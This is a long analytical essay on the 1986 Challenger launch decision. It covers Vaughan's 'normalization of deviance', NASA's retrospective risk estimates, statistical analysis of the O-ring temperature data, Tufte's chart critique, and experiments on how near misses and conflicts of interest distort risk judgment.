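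Those engineers had little power to act on their doubts. Robert Ebeling came to believe Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Another engineer, whom Vaughan quotes as an example of conformity, said he should have done everything he could to get "it" stopped but was "not of that grade structure". Someone who disagreed and felt powerless could equally have said this.

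Before publication, Vaughan sent her manuscript to the NASA and Thiokol staff she had interviewed. Only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, saying, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' agreement is useful evidence, though some of them were managers whom the book cleared of misconduct. Vaughan has since given more weight to power. In *System Effects* she faults the Rogers Commission for overlooking how managers' authority stifled engineers' input in crucial decisions. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to her own claim that managers and engineers reached their decisions in agreement.

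### A popular term and its meanings

The phrase "normalization of deviance" is now common, but people often use it more loosely than Vaughan did. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on an American patient-safety website, attributes the accident partly to "a tendency toward secrecy within silos", although Vaughan had argued that the information problem did not depend on individuals keeping secrets. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, she saw journalists adopt her concepts whether or not they quoted her. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), Vaughan recalls that working with the media often felt like "losing control over my ideas".

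Vaughan contributed to this looseness by applying the concept so broadly that it cannot by itself distinguish a dangerous slide from ordinary adaptation. In an interview in *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), she said that the principle "applies across the board", from NASA to families. In *Theorizing disaster* she suggested that it might help explain how social workers come to overlook abuse in foster homes, and even how societies became more open about sex. She concluded that the gradual acceptance of anomalies "is part of all change".

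Forty years after the accident, Vaughan still defends her central finding. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'*, she recalls expecting to find "amoral, calculating managers" and finding "something completely different" in the archives. NASA had a clear decision-making structure and consistently followed it, she says, and its engineers could not observe the O-rings during a flight, so they had to learn from the hardware that came back. The same article defines normalization of deviance as the process by which departures from norms, "in this instance, safety protocols", become ingrained. Vaughan originally argued, more surprisingly, that the hardware had departed from its design and that people accepted this largely by following the protocols.

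## How large the error was: estimates before and after the accident

Management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was wrong, as all four explanations require. The size of the error depends on how dangerous the shuttle really was, which can't be measured directly from a record of which shuttles came back. In NASA's most thorough reconstruction, published 25 years after the accident, the estimated risk on Challenger's last flight was about 1 in 10. If that is right, managers underestimated the risk by a factor of 10,000, and the engineers who said 1 in 100 underestimated it by a factor of 10.

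### What 24 safe flights proved

If every flight has the same probability p of being lost, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − p)^24, and the chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss on flight 25 is p(1 − p)^24.

| Assumed loss probability | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of 24 safe flights, then a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98 percent | 0.001 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 79 percent | 0.79 percent |
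| 1 in 25 | 38 percent | 1.50 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 8 percent | 0.80 percent |

The 24 safe flights favored the managers' figure over the engineers' by only about 1.3 to 1, and they did not rule out a risk much higher than either figure. Statisticians often quote a 95 percent upper bound, which here is the probability of loss per flight, p, that would have given 24 safe flights only a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 − p)^24 = 0.05 gives p = 0.117, so by this standard the record ruled out only loss rates above about 1 in 8.5 flights.

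With the one loss included, the flight record favors 1 in 100 over 1 in 100,000 by nearly 800 to 1. Someone who was 99 percent sure of the managers' figure before the first flight, and gave the engineers' figure the remaining 1 percent, should have been only 11 percent sure of the managers' figure after the accident. Silveira still defended 1 in 100,000 for the boosters five weeks later. He would have needed to be about 99.9 percent sure of that figure before the first flight to still find it the more likely of the two.

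The same record provides almost no evidence about whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, because a first loss on flight 25 is about equally likely in both cases. The best fit is 1 in 25, because one flight in 25 ended in a loss. The claim that the engineers were too optimistic therefore needs other evidence.

Some evidence of a higher risk existed before the accident. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite work by the risk analyst Kaplan, who showed that the shuttle's near misses could have pointed to a much higher failure probability than the early studies gave. They add that the astronauts knew the risk was probably higher because they had seen minor failures in flight, such as a faulty cabin switch.

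### Estimates after the accident

Even the official estimate from before the accident is uncertain. Feynman's appendix to the Rogers Commission's report made the figure of 1 in 100,000 famous, but Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of shuttle operations, later gave the pre-accident estimate as 1 in 10,000, in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) charts two early studies that also disagreed widely. The Wiggins analysis, in which NASA chose the booster failure rates, gave 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, while the Weatherwax analysis, based on past launches, gave 1 in 35.

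After Challenger, NASA hired outside consultants to calculate the risk. An assessment for the Galileo launch, which covered only the ascent, gave a median of 1 in 78. In 1995 NASA funded its first attempt to assess the whole flight, which put the risk between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230. The chart by Benjamin and colleagues gives a single value of 1 in 131, dated 1985. The date is apparently a misprint, since no such assessment existed before the accident.

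The consultants had limited resources in 1995, so they assumed that a number of components added negligible risk. They also left out some external dangers, including micrometeoroids that hit anything other than the heat-shield tiles. NASA later found this omission to be serious. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, reports that micrometeoroids and orbital debris were the largest single danger in NASA's 2009 assessment. They had a 1 in 277 chance of destroying the shuttle and made up 31 percent of the total risk.

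NASA's estimates also became more optimistic for a while. A limited assessment in 1998 put the risk at 1 in 234, a third of that calculated for Galileo. According to The New York Times (2005), more realistic studies in the early 2000s raised the figure to 1 in 123. After Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA put it at roughly 1 in 100. Foam insulation from the External Tank had punctured Columbia's wing during launch, letting in hot gas when the shuttle reentered the atmosphere.

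The table includes the last full assessment, which Boyer's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (2017) presents with its range of uncertainty. It also includes the complete flight record of 135 missions, the total given in NASA's *Ascension* (2026).

| Year | Who made the estimate | Method | Loss probability per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | NASA management | Engineering judgment | 1 in 100,000 |
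| Before 1986 | Wiggins, for NASA | Calculation with booster failure rates chosen by NASA | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Before 1986 | Working engineers | Informal estimates and the record of older rockets | About 1 in 100 |
| Before 1986 | Weatherwax, for the Air Force | Past launches | 1 in 35 |
| By 1989 | Consultants, for the Galileo launch | Probabilistic assessment of the ascent | 1 in 78 (median) |
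| 1995 | Consultants, for NASA | First assessment of all flight phases | 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 |
| 1998 | NASA | Limited probabilistic assessment | 1 in 234 |
| 2006 | NASA | Full assessment | 1 in 67 (1 in 45 to 1 in 100) |
| 2009 | NASA | Full assessment, with changes made after Columbia | 1 in 85 (1 in 59 to 1 in 123) |
| 2011 | NASA | Last full assessment | 1 in 90 (1 in 63 to 1 in 127) |
| 1981–2011 | Flight record | 2 losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

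Hamlin and colleagues wrote that their estimate of 1 in 85 agreed well with the record, which then stood at 2 losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. The comparison is a weak test of the estimate, because two losses in about 130 flights are consistent with a constant risk anywhere from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 560. The record also averages over 28 years of changes to the shuttle, whereas the estimate covers only the shuttle as it was in 2009.

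None of the later assessments directly estimates how dangerous the shuttle was in January 1986, because they came after NASA had redesigned the booster joint and made many other changes. To estimate the earlier risk, analysts had to remove the effects of those changes from their calculations.

### NASA's retrospective

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the latest assessment to calculate the risk at important points in the program, beginning with the first flight. Boyer, who headed the analysis branch at Johnson, compared the method to peeling an onion. The analysts started with the final vehicle, removed one improvement at a time, and recalculated the risk after each step.

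By this estimate, the chance of losing the shuttle and crew was about 1 in 12 on the first flight and 1 in 10 on Challenger's last. The redesign after the accident cut the risk by about 40 percent, to 1 in 17, and it eventually fell to 1 in 90. Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The risk fell in steps, usually after something had gone badly wrong.

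Some changes made the shuttle more dangerous. The first crews had ejection seats, and *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a follow-up paper by NASA's safety staff, lists disabling them among the changes that increased risk. In the late 1990s NASA had to stop using Freon to apply foam to the External Tank. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80 percent. NASA noticed the extra strikes immediately, but its analysts only later worked out their effect on the total risk. The optimistic assessment of 1 in 234 was made around the same time, in 1998.

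*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a Florida Today article from February 2011 that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for the next 16. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) noted that month that the newspaper was describing an internal study before its release. The published paper gives a slightly lower risk for the first flight, 1 in 12. This may be because it counted the shuttle's ejection seats as a chance for the crew to survive. Orr (2015) quotes one of the paper's accident scenarios, with a probability of 1 in 600, in which a software error destroys the shuttle during ascent "and ejection seats fail to save the crew". The earlier version may have left the seats out, which would have given a higher risk, but this is a guess. Both versions give 1 in 10 for Challenger.

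That figure applies to the shuttle as NASA built and operated it in the mid-1980s. It is the same for warm and cold launches, so it does not include any extra danger from the weather on 28 January.

The 1 in 10 estimate may be too high. At that risk, NASA would have had only an 8 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely. The retrospective's risks also add up to roughly six expected losses over all 135 flights, whereas NASA lost two shuttles. With six expected, the chance of two or fewer is about 6 percent. NASA may have been lucky, but hindsight may also have inflated the estimates, because the analysts knew which two failures had destroyed shuttles. However, the calculation leaves out any danger that never appeared in 30 years, which would make the true risk higher.

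The risk in 1986 was probably between 1 in 10 and 1 in 50. If so, the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of two to ten, and the managers by a factor of 2,000 to 10,000.

John Shannon, the shuttle program manager in 2011, told Florida Today that NASA now understood the real risk, "but there was no way to know at the time." This is a reasonable defense of the engineers. Whether it also excuses the managers depends on how much of the risk an analyst could have calculated in 1986.

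### Known and underappreciated risks

Benjamin and colleagues used the retrospective to estimate what a detailed assessment would have found without knowledge of the later accidents. Challenger had revealed the danger of booster failure, and Columbia the danger of debris during ascent, so the researchers replaced the early probabilities of these two failures with much lower modern ones and left the rest unchanged. This reduced the total risk for the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. The difference represents what they call unknown and underappreciated risks.

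Just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was 1 in 10, about five times the risk from known dangers. A careful assessment at the time would therefore have given about 1 in 50. Management's figure of 1 in 100,000 was 2,000 times lower than that assessment and 10,000 times lower than the actual risk. Analysts might have missed a factor of 5 through ignorance, but they could have avoided the other factor of 2,000 with the knowledge they had. Shannon was right that nobody could have calculated 1 in 10 with confidence, but a competent analyst could have ruled out 1 in 100,000.

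The factor of 5 may understate NASA's error. It assumes that the analysts would have treated the boosters as nearly as safe as they became after the redesign, with a catastrophic failure on about 1 flight in 1,500. But solid rockets had a long record of failures, which Weatherwax used to reach an estimate of 1 in 35, and by 1986 engineers had seen hot gas reach the O-rings many times. An assessment that accounted for this evidence would have counted some of the booster risk as known.

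Other new rockets have also failed more often than their builders expected. According to *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, one whose faults have largely been removed through testing and flight. The first flights therefore fail more often than predicted. Worldwide, 390 of 4,378 launches failed between 1957 and 1999, or about 1 in 11.

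Benjamin and colleagues proposed that builders of a new system add a margin for the risks they do not yet understand, expressed as a multiple of the known risk. If the margin is four times the known risk, the true risk is likely to be five times the known risk, so the builders would have to get the known risk below 1 in 500 to show that the chance of loss is below 1 in 100. The researchers linked the size of the margin to schedule pressure, management and technology.

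| Margin, as a multiple of known risk | Pressure and management | Technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | Four launch programs after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management | Largely familiar | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; somewhat hierarchical | New, or used in new ways | Atlas, first 75 flights |
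| About 2 | Significant time pressure, but safety comes first; inclusive management | New, or used in new ways | The shuttle, if managers had put safety first |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; somewhat hierarchical | New, or used in new ways | The shuttle, first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical | Far beyond existing knowledge | Molniya and Soyuz, first 75 flights |

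Delta and Atlas were American rockets, and Molniya and Soyuz were closely related Soviet ones that the researchers treated as a single program. In the table, hidden danger increases with pressure, but with only four programs that differed in many ways, nobody can separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of the technology. Soviet engineers built Molniya and Soyuz in a great hurry with very new technology, while Delta's builders started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

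Some rows have even less support. The claim that better management would have halved the shuttle's margin, from 4 to 2, compares the real program with a hypothetical one. Delta's margin is inconsistent with the paper's statement that Delta's initial risk was more or less equal to its known risk, which would make the margin zero. The researchers also knew how often each program's rockets had failed when they rated its pressure and management.

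They found similar ratios in other fields. A major 1975 study put the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, but the actual rate has been about 1 in 5,000, four times as high. In one standard method for predicting human error, a constant lack of time makes mistakes up to five times as likely. The nuclear figure supports the general idea of a margin but doesn't measure the effect of pressure. The human-error figure applies to a person with too little time for a task, not to a program with too many launches to make.

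The zero margin after 125 flights also calls for caution. Benjamin and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the failure records, in which total risk halves about every 40 flights. For the shuttle, a smooth curve hides the pattern Hamlin found, in which safety improved little until an accident forced a change. Columbia was lost on the program's 113th flight to a danger that had been present since the first. Repeated flights reduce the hidden risk only if engineers find the faults and managers agree to fix them.

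Even if pressure does increase the margin, it could do so in two ways. A hurried program may build hardware with more faults, or its people may look less hard for faults and take the ones they find less seriously. Only the second would be a bias in judgment, and failure rates alone are not enough to distinguish it from the first.

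## What the seal data showed before the launch

If the record of seal damage plainly showed that cold was dangerous, pressure is the natural explanation for the launch, but competent people could have misread an ambiguous record without any pressure. The Rogers Commission thought the record was clear and wrote that damage was almost a certainty when a joint was colder than 65 °F. The numbers mostly support this, but nobody had put them together before the accident. They also describe damage to the seals rather than the loss of a shuttle.

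### The record by temperature

By late January 1986, NASA had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 of its 24 shuttle flights. Seven of those 23 flights had what the Rogers Commission called thermal distress in at least one field joint, meaning erosion, blow-by or excessive heating of an O-ring.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage | What inspectors found in the field joints |
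|---|---|---|---|
| 53 °F | 1 | 1 | Erosion and blow-by in two joints, and a heated secondary ring in one of them |
| 57 °F | 1 | 1 | Erosion in one joint |
| 58 °F | 1 | 1 | Erosion in one joint |
| 63 °F | 1 | 1 | Heating in one joint |
| 66–69 °F | 6 | 0 | No damage |
| 70 °F | 4 | 2 | Erosion in one joint on each of two flights |
| 72–73 °F | 2 | 0 | No damage |
| 75 °F | 2 | 1 | Blow-by in two joints |
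| 76–81 °F | 5 | 0 | No damage |

All four flights launched below 65 °F had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* notes that textbook copies of these data disagree in places. The contrast between cold and warm flights does not depend on the disputed entries.

The flights with damage don't show the pattern on their own. They launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 °F, which suggests that damage could happen in cool or warm weather. But most launches took place in warm weather, so if temperature made no difference, about six of these seven flights should have been warm, and only three were. The Rogers Commission found that managers made the mistake of looking only at the damaged flights on the eve of the launch. The statistician Simonoff (1999) wrote that a plot of all the flights would have raised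 some alarm, but that nobody made one.

Seven of the 23 flights in the full record had seal damage, including the four coldest. There are 8,855 ways to choose four flights out of 23, and 35 ways to choose four out of the seven with damage. If temperature were irrelevant, the probability that the four coldest flights would all have damage would be 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4 percent.

That figure overstates the evidence that cold caused the damage, because the 65 °F cutoff was chosen after looking at the data. With a cutoff of 60 °F, there are three colder flights, all with damage, and the probability rises to 2 percent. With a cutoff of 70 °F, four of the ten colder flights had damage, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 34 percent of the time. Engineers in 1985 were also considering several other possible causes, including the putty, the humidity and the way workers assembled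 the joints. Someone who checks ten possible causes has roughly a 10 percent chance of finding at least one coincidence as unlikely as 1 in 100. Temperature was a more plausible cause than most, however, because Thiokol had named it as a factor after the cold flight of January 1985 and there was a physical reason to suspect it.

Counting the nozzle joints would also have made any link between temperature and damage harder to detect. Fourteen of the 23 flights had damage in a field joint or a nozzle joint. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the four coldest flights would all be among those 14 about 11 percent of the time.

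### The leak check and the ground tests

NASA raised the pressure of its field-joint leak check to 200 pounds per square inch in early 1984, and all four cold flights came after that. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, so it might have caused the damage that seems to come from cold.

| Leak-check pressure | Damage below 65 °F | Damage at 66 °F or above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or 100 pounds | No flights | 1 of 8 flights |
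| 200 pounds | 4 of 4 flights | 2 of 11 flights |

The Rogers Commission wrote that over half the flights with the stronger check had field-joint damage, but its own table lists six of 15. The four coldest flights were all among those six. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance of that would be 15 in 1,365, or about 1.1 percent, so the link between cold and damage holds among these flights too. The stronger check made little difference on warm flights, 12 percent of which had damage before the change and 18 percent after it.

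The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* also found, in a more formal analysis of field-joint erosion, that temperature had a statistically significant effect and leak-check pressure did not. The report calls the pressure result "curious" because the Commission had blamed the pressure. The two causes may have worked together, with the leak check leaving holes in the putty that let gas reach a ring too cold and stiff to seal in time. The flight record can't confirm this because NASA never launched in the cold after a lower-pressure leak check. The uncertainty made no practical difference to Challenger, whose joints had been tested at the higher pressure.

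Ground tests are a better argument for the managers. Roger Boisjoly's account of the teleconference, on the Online Ethics Center website, includes a Thiokol chart of O-ring temperatures. Four motors on the chart had fired on test stands with their O-rings at 47 to 52 °F, colder than on any flight, and none had field-joint damage. If these firings count as four more cold launches, the probability of seeing so much damage in the cold by chance rises from 0.4 to about 9 percent. A manager could reasonably cite these tests, though they deserve less weight than flights because a single motor has three field joints where a shuttle had six, and because the Commission's table lists no leak check for them.

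Thiokol's laboratory tests showed that O-rings recovered their shape more slowly at lower temperatures. In early 1985 Arnold Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates 0.030 inch apart, somewhat more slowly than a joint opens in flight. At 100 °F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had still not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

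A real joint opens fully in about 0.6 seconds. Taken literally, Thompson's result meant that even a ring at 75 °F was too slow, although most warm flights came back with no damage. Gas pressure presumably helped the rings seal in a motor, but the plate test used none. The test was good evidence that cold made sealing harder, but it could not establish the temperature at which a joint would fail.

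### From damaged rings to a lost shuttle

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the 23 flights to work out what NASA could have predicted for a launch with the joints at 31 °F, as they were on Challenger. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of an event:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT

Here p is the chance that a given field joint suffers damage, and T is the joint's temperature. One version of the model used the number of damaged joints out of six on each flight, and another used only whether a flight had any damage. The method gave strong evidence of a temperature effect without requiring a cutoff between cold and warm flights.

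A refit of the data in course material from Montana State University gives a = 5.20 and b = −0.118. In this fit, each 1 °F drop in temperature raises the odds of damage by about 13 percent. The estimated chance of damage in any one joint is 2.5 percent at 75 °F, 26 percent at 53 °F and 82 percent at 31 °F. For Challenger, the fit predicts some damage in about five of the six joints.

Seal damage had not yet destroyed a shuttle, so the three statisticians also estimated the chance that a field joint would fail catastrophically. Their estimate was at least 13 percent at 31 °F and at least 2 percent at 60 °F. Waiting for a warm day might therefore have removed most of the danger. But even the 60 °F figure is 2,000 times management's estimate for the whole shuttle, and it covers only the field joints.

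Kaplan, the risk analyst whose estimate exceeded those of the early studies, used near misses in a Bayesian calculation to estimate the risk of accidents that had not happened yet. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains that in Bayesian methods, an analyst starts with a range of possible failure rates, gives each a weight, and then increases the weight of the rates that best predict the evidence. Near misses are far more informative than a short run of safe flights, because in each one some of the steps toward an accident took place.

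To illustrate the method, the National Research Council did a calculation of this kind for the field joints at 31 °F. It broke the accident into four steps and used near misses to estimate the probabilities of the first three.

| Step | Evidence | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gas erodes the primary ring | Field-joint erosion on 23 flights, extended to 31 °F | 95 percent |
| Gas also gets past the eroded ring | 7 of 24 eroded rings, in field and nozzle joints | 29 percent |
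| Gas then erodes or heats the secondary ring | 2 of those 7 cases | 29 percent |
| The secondary ring fails | No cases | Unknown |

The first three steps multiply to about 8 percent per joint. If s is the unknown chance that the secondary ring then fails, the chance of losing at least one of six joints is:

1 − (1 − 0.079s)^6

This comes to 11 percent if s is one quarter. In July 1985 Boisjoly had called the outcome in such a case a "jump ball". If that means s is one half, the result is about 22 percent. If the secondary ring was certain to fail, s is 1 and the result is 39 percent.

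These numbers look more exact than they are. Two cases out of seven are very little evidence. Suppose an analyst began by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After seeing those seven cases, the analyst would put the true rate anywhere between about 11 and 60 percent. When the Council carried all such uncertainties through its calculation, its 90 percent range for the chance of a field-joint failure, with s at one quarter, was 1 to 12 percent.

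The largest uncertainty comes from the cold. Challenger's joints were 22 °F colder than those on any earlier flight, and the 23 flights covered a range of only 28 °F. The Council's 90 percent range for the chance of erosion in each joint at 31 °F was 50 to 100 percent. Even at 50 percent, at least one of the six joints would almost certainly erode. But the Council's range assumes that the curve keeps its shape far below the temperatures used to fit it. The joints might have worsened faster or more slowly than the curve implies.

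Both analyses also benefit from hindsight, since they were written after cold had become a leading suspected cause of the accident. They rely on the same flights, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Tufte's charge against the engineers

The best-known criticism of Thiokol's engineers is that they explained this evidence badly. Edward Tufte, in *Visual Explanations* (1997), a book on the display of information, argued that the accident had "a clear proximate cause", the failure to see the link between cool weather and O-ring damage on earlier flights. He found that the 13 charts Thiokol sent to NASA the night before the launch lacked the names of the people who prepared them, and that one chart used three different names for the same rocket. More seriously, the chart of earlier damage had no temperatures, and the charts as a whole left out the temperatures for 92 percent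 of the flights.

Tufte also thought that the engineers had focused on the wrong kind of damage, blow-by. It had happened at 53 °F in January 1985 but also at 75 °F that October, so NASA could easily answer them. He combined erosion, heating and blow-by into one damage score for each flight and plotted it against temperature. The coldest flight scored 11 and the October flight scored 4. With the right plot or table, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather."

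Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers could not have drawn this plot. The engineers knew the O-ring temperature for only two flights, those at 53 and 75 °F. Boisjoly had asked for the air temperature at every launch in September 1985 but had not received it. Air temperatures would not have been enough anyway, because a joint warms up slowly. On the January 1985 flight, the most alarming one, the air had reached 64 °F by launch while the rings, after days of cold, were still at about 53 °F, so an engineer with only the weather records would have plotted it as a mild launch.

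They also defended the focus on blow-by, and the evidence supports them. Erosion can damage a ring that has already sealed, whereas blow-by means that the ring has not sealed, and the engineers expected cold to cause a disaster by keeping a ring from sealing. The deepest erosion in any field joint had occurred at 70 °F, so a chart of erosion depth would have been a poor argument against launching in the cold. Blow-by was also worse on the colder of the two flights that had it. At 53 °F, inspectors found jet-black soot along 80 degrees of one joint's circumference and 110 degrees of another's. At 75 °F, the soot was light gray and covered 30 to 40 degrees of the circumference.

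According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers argued only that NASA should not launch a faulty joint so far outside its experience, and did not claim to have proved a correlation. Privately they thought the shuttle should not fly until the joint was fixed, but NASA had decided in August to keep flying.

Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in the reply, so it is not a neutral account, and it has errors. Its list of troublesome flights omits two of the four cold flights with field-joint damage, those of February 1984 (57 °F) and April 1984 (63 °F). Boisjoly was one of the engineers closest to the problem, and he helped write this history 16 years later, so the pattern was probably not obvious to him in 1986. Robison and colleagues also accused Tufte of mixing air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. But the Commission's report, one of his main sources, gives a joint temperature for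 every flight, so any mixing may have started there.

Tufte was right that the flights without damage held the missing information, but he was too sure that a better chart would have stopped the launch. *On the Challenger Disaster* (2017), a set of University of Wisconsin–Madison course notes, points out that the pattern in his scatterplot is also based on little data and depends on how one treats outliers. Marshall's managers already accepted some damage, so a plot showing more of it in the cold might only have started an argument about margins.

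### What anyone could have known

NASA could have looked for a link between cold and joint damage before the night of 27 January. When its headquarters reviewed the joint on 19 August 1985, it had inspected boosters from 18 flights. All three cold flights had field-joint damage, compared with two of the 15 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all three cold flights having damage would be about 1.2 percent. Analysts then had five months to calculate joint temperatures, fit a curve and test O-rings near freezing. A modest study could have shown that cold launches needed a limit until someone knew more, though it could not have proved that a joint would fail at 31 °F.

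The night before the launch, the people on the conference call had two flights that seemed to conflict, four successful ground firings, and a laboratory test that was hard to apply to a real motor. They could have seen that the worst leak had come on the coldest flight, that there was a good physical reason for it, and that the forecast was more than 20 °F colder still. That was enough to justify waiting for a warmer day, although they could not have calculated a 13 percent chance of disaster from the evidence they had.

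The evidence was therefore unclear enough that an honest manager could doubt that cold had caused the earlier damage. But it gave nobody good reason to be confident that the joint would seal near freezing, so the managers' willingness to launch needs further explanation, and organizational pressure is a plausible one.

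## Whether pressure changes judgment: experiments, comparisons and Columbia

Pressure from schedules, budgets and customers could have affected NASA's managers in three ways. They might have known the risk was high and told others it was low. They might have given their honest opinion but accepted more risk than before. Or the pressure might have changed the opinion itself. The remedy depends on which of these happened. If managers misstate a risk they understand, outsiders mainly need to see the documents and talk to the engineers. If managers only lower their standard for launching, someone outside the program needs the power to stop a launch. If their estimate is sincere but wrong, disclosure is much less useful because the documents will contain the same error, and outsiders need an estimate from people with no stake in the result.

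Testimony given after an accident is a poor guide to what people believed before it. Experimenters have an advantage because they can give people a reason to favor one answer and then pay them to be accurate.

### Near misses and the feeling of safety

A near miss could make people more careful or reassure them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as favorably as the successful one, and the manager who failed quite differently. An organization that promotes people based on such ratings will reward some of them for luck.

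In further experiments, people chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one that Dillon and Tinsley describe, everyone saw data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information took the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association, since a near miss resembles a success, while the estimate comes from applying rules. If so, a NASA engineer could have kept quoting a 1 in 100 chance of failure while worrying less about each launch.

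A safe flight with an eroded seal should reassure engineers only slightly. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance that an eroded seal destroys the shuttle is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. The average risk is about 5.1 percent. After one safe flight with an eroded seal, it should fall to about 4.8 percent.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimated later danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. *Near-Miss Deterrence*, a study of cheating, similarly found in two experiments with 2,049 participants that people who cheated and narrowly escaped punishment cheated less afterwards.

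In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, another researcher, Kirshner (2021), followed up the original work with four new studies on the idea that near misses lead people to neglect base rates, meaning how often such things fail in general. Kirshner proposed that the neglect is worse when people think about concrete details, because they then give more weight to the case in front of them. Reviewing eroded O-rings one after another would encourage such concrete thinking.

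These experiments show that a run of lucky escapes can make people overconfident even without pressure to meet a schedule. The closest evidence on pressure comes from records of in-flight anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, researchers found that the agency was better at recognizing near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project. But the researchers could count only recorded near misses, so they could not distinguish staff who noticed a near miss and kept quiet from staff who took it for a success.

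### Working for one side

Experiments on conflicts of interest test private belief more directly. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five accounting cases with no clear answer under the rules. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others. The difference is modest, but the auditors were under only modest pressure, since they never met a client and did not have to justify their answers. They also had reason to be careful, because all had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

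In a second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a company, and each of them had an agent. All four read the same information. The agents advised their own side, then gave the experimenters a private valuation, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent who came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3. A third experiment repeated the procedure with another 112 people.

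| Experiment | Average private valuation by buyers' agents | Average private valuation by sellers' agents | Experts' valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $14 million |
| Third | $11.3 million | $16.5 million | $14 million |

In the second experiment, the average valuation on each side was too far off to earn the bonus. If the agents had known the fair value and merely exaggerated it for their clients, they could have dropped the exaggeration and earned it, so they more likely believed their biased figures.

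The agents had some idea that they were biased but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents in the second experiment thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third, 57 percent of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25 percent were. This fits the theory of "moral seduction", which holds that professionals often do not realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues proposed the theory in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006).

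In the second experiment, some agents earned a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client for future business. Moore and colleagues found no significant effect of these arrangements on the agents' private valuations. Even agents on the flat fee favored their clients, although they gained nothing by it. But each combination of side and payment had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

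These results may not apply to NASA. A $3 reward is a weak incentive to be accurate, and a safety engineer has much stronger ones, including the lives of the crew. A NASA manager also had a far greater stake in the shuttle than these agents had in clients they had only just met. The effect was also far smaller than the gap in the shuttle estimates. Sellers' agents valued the company at 1.8 times as much as buyers' agents did, whereas NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of a thousand. Biases can compound, since multiplying ten judgments that are each too low by half gives a result about a thousand times too low, but NASA's managers did not reach 1 in 100,000 that way.

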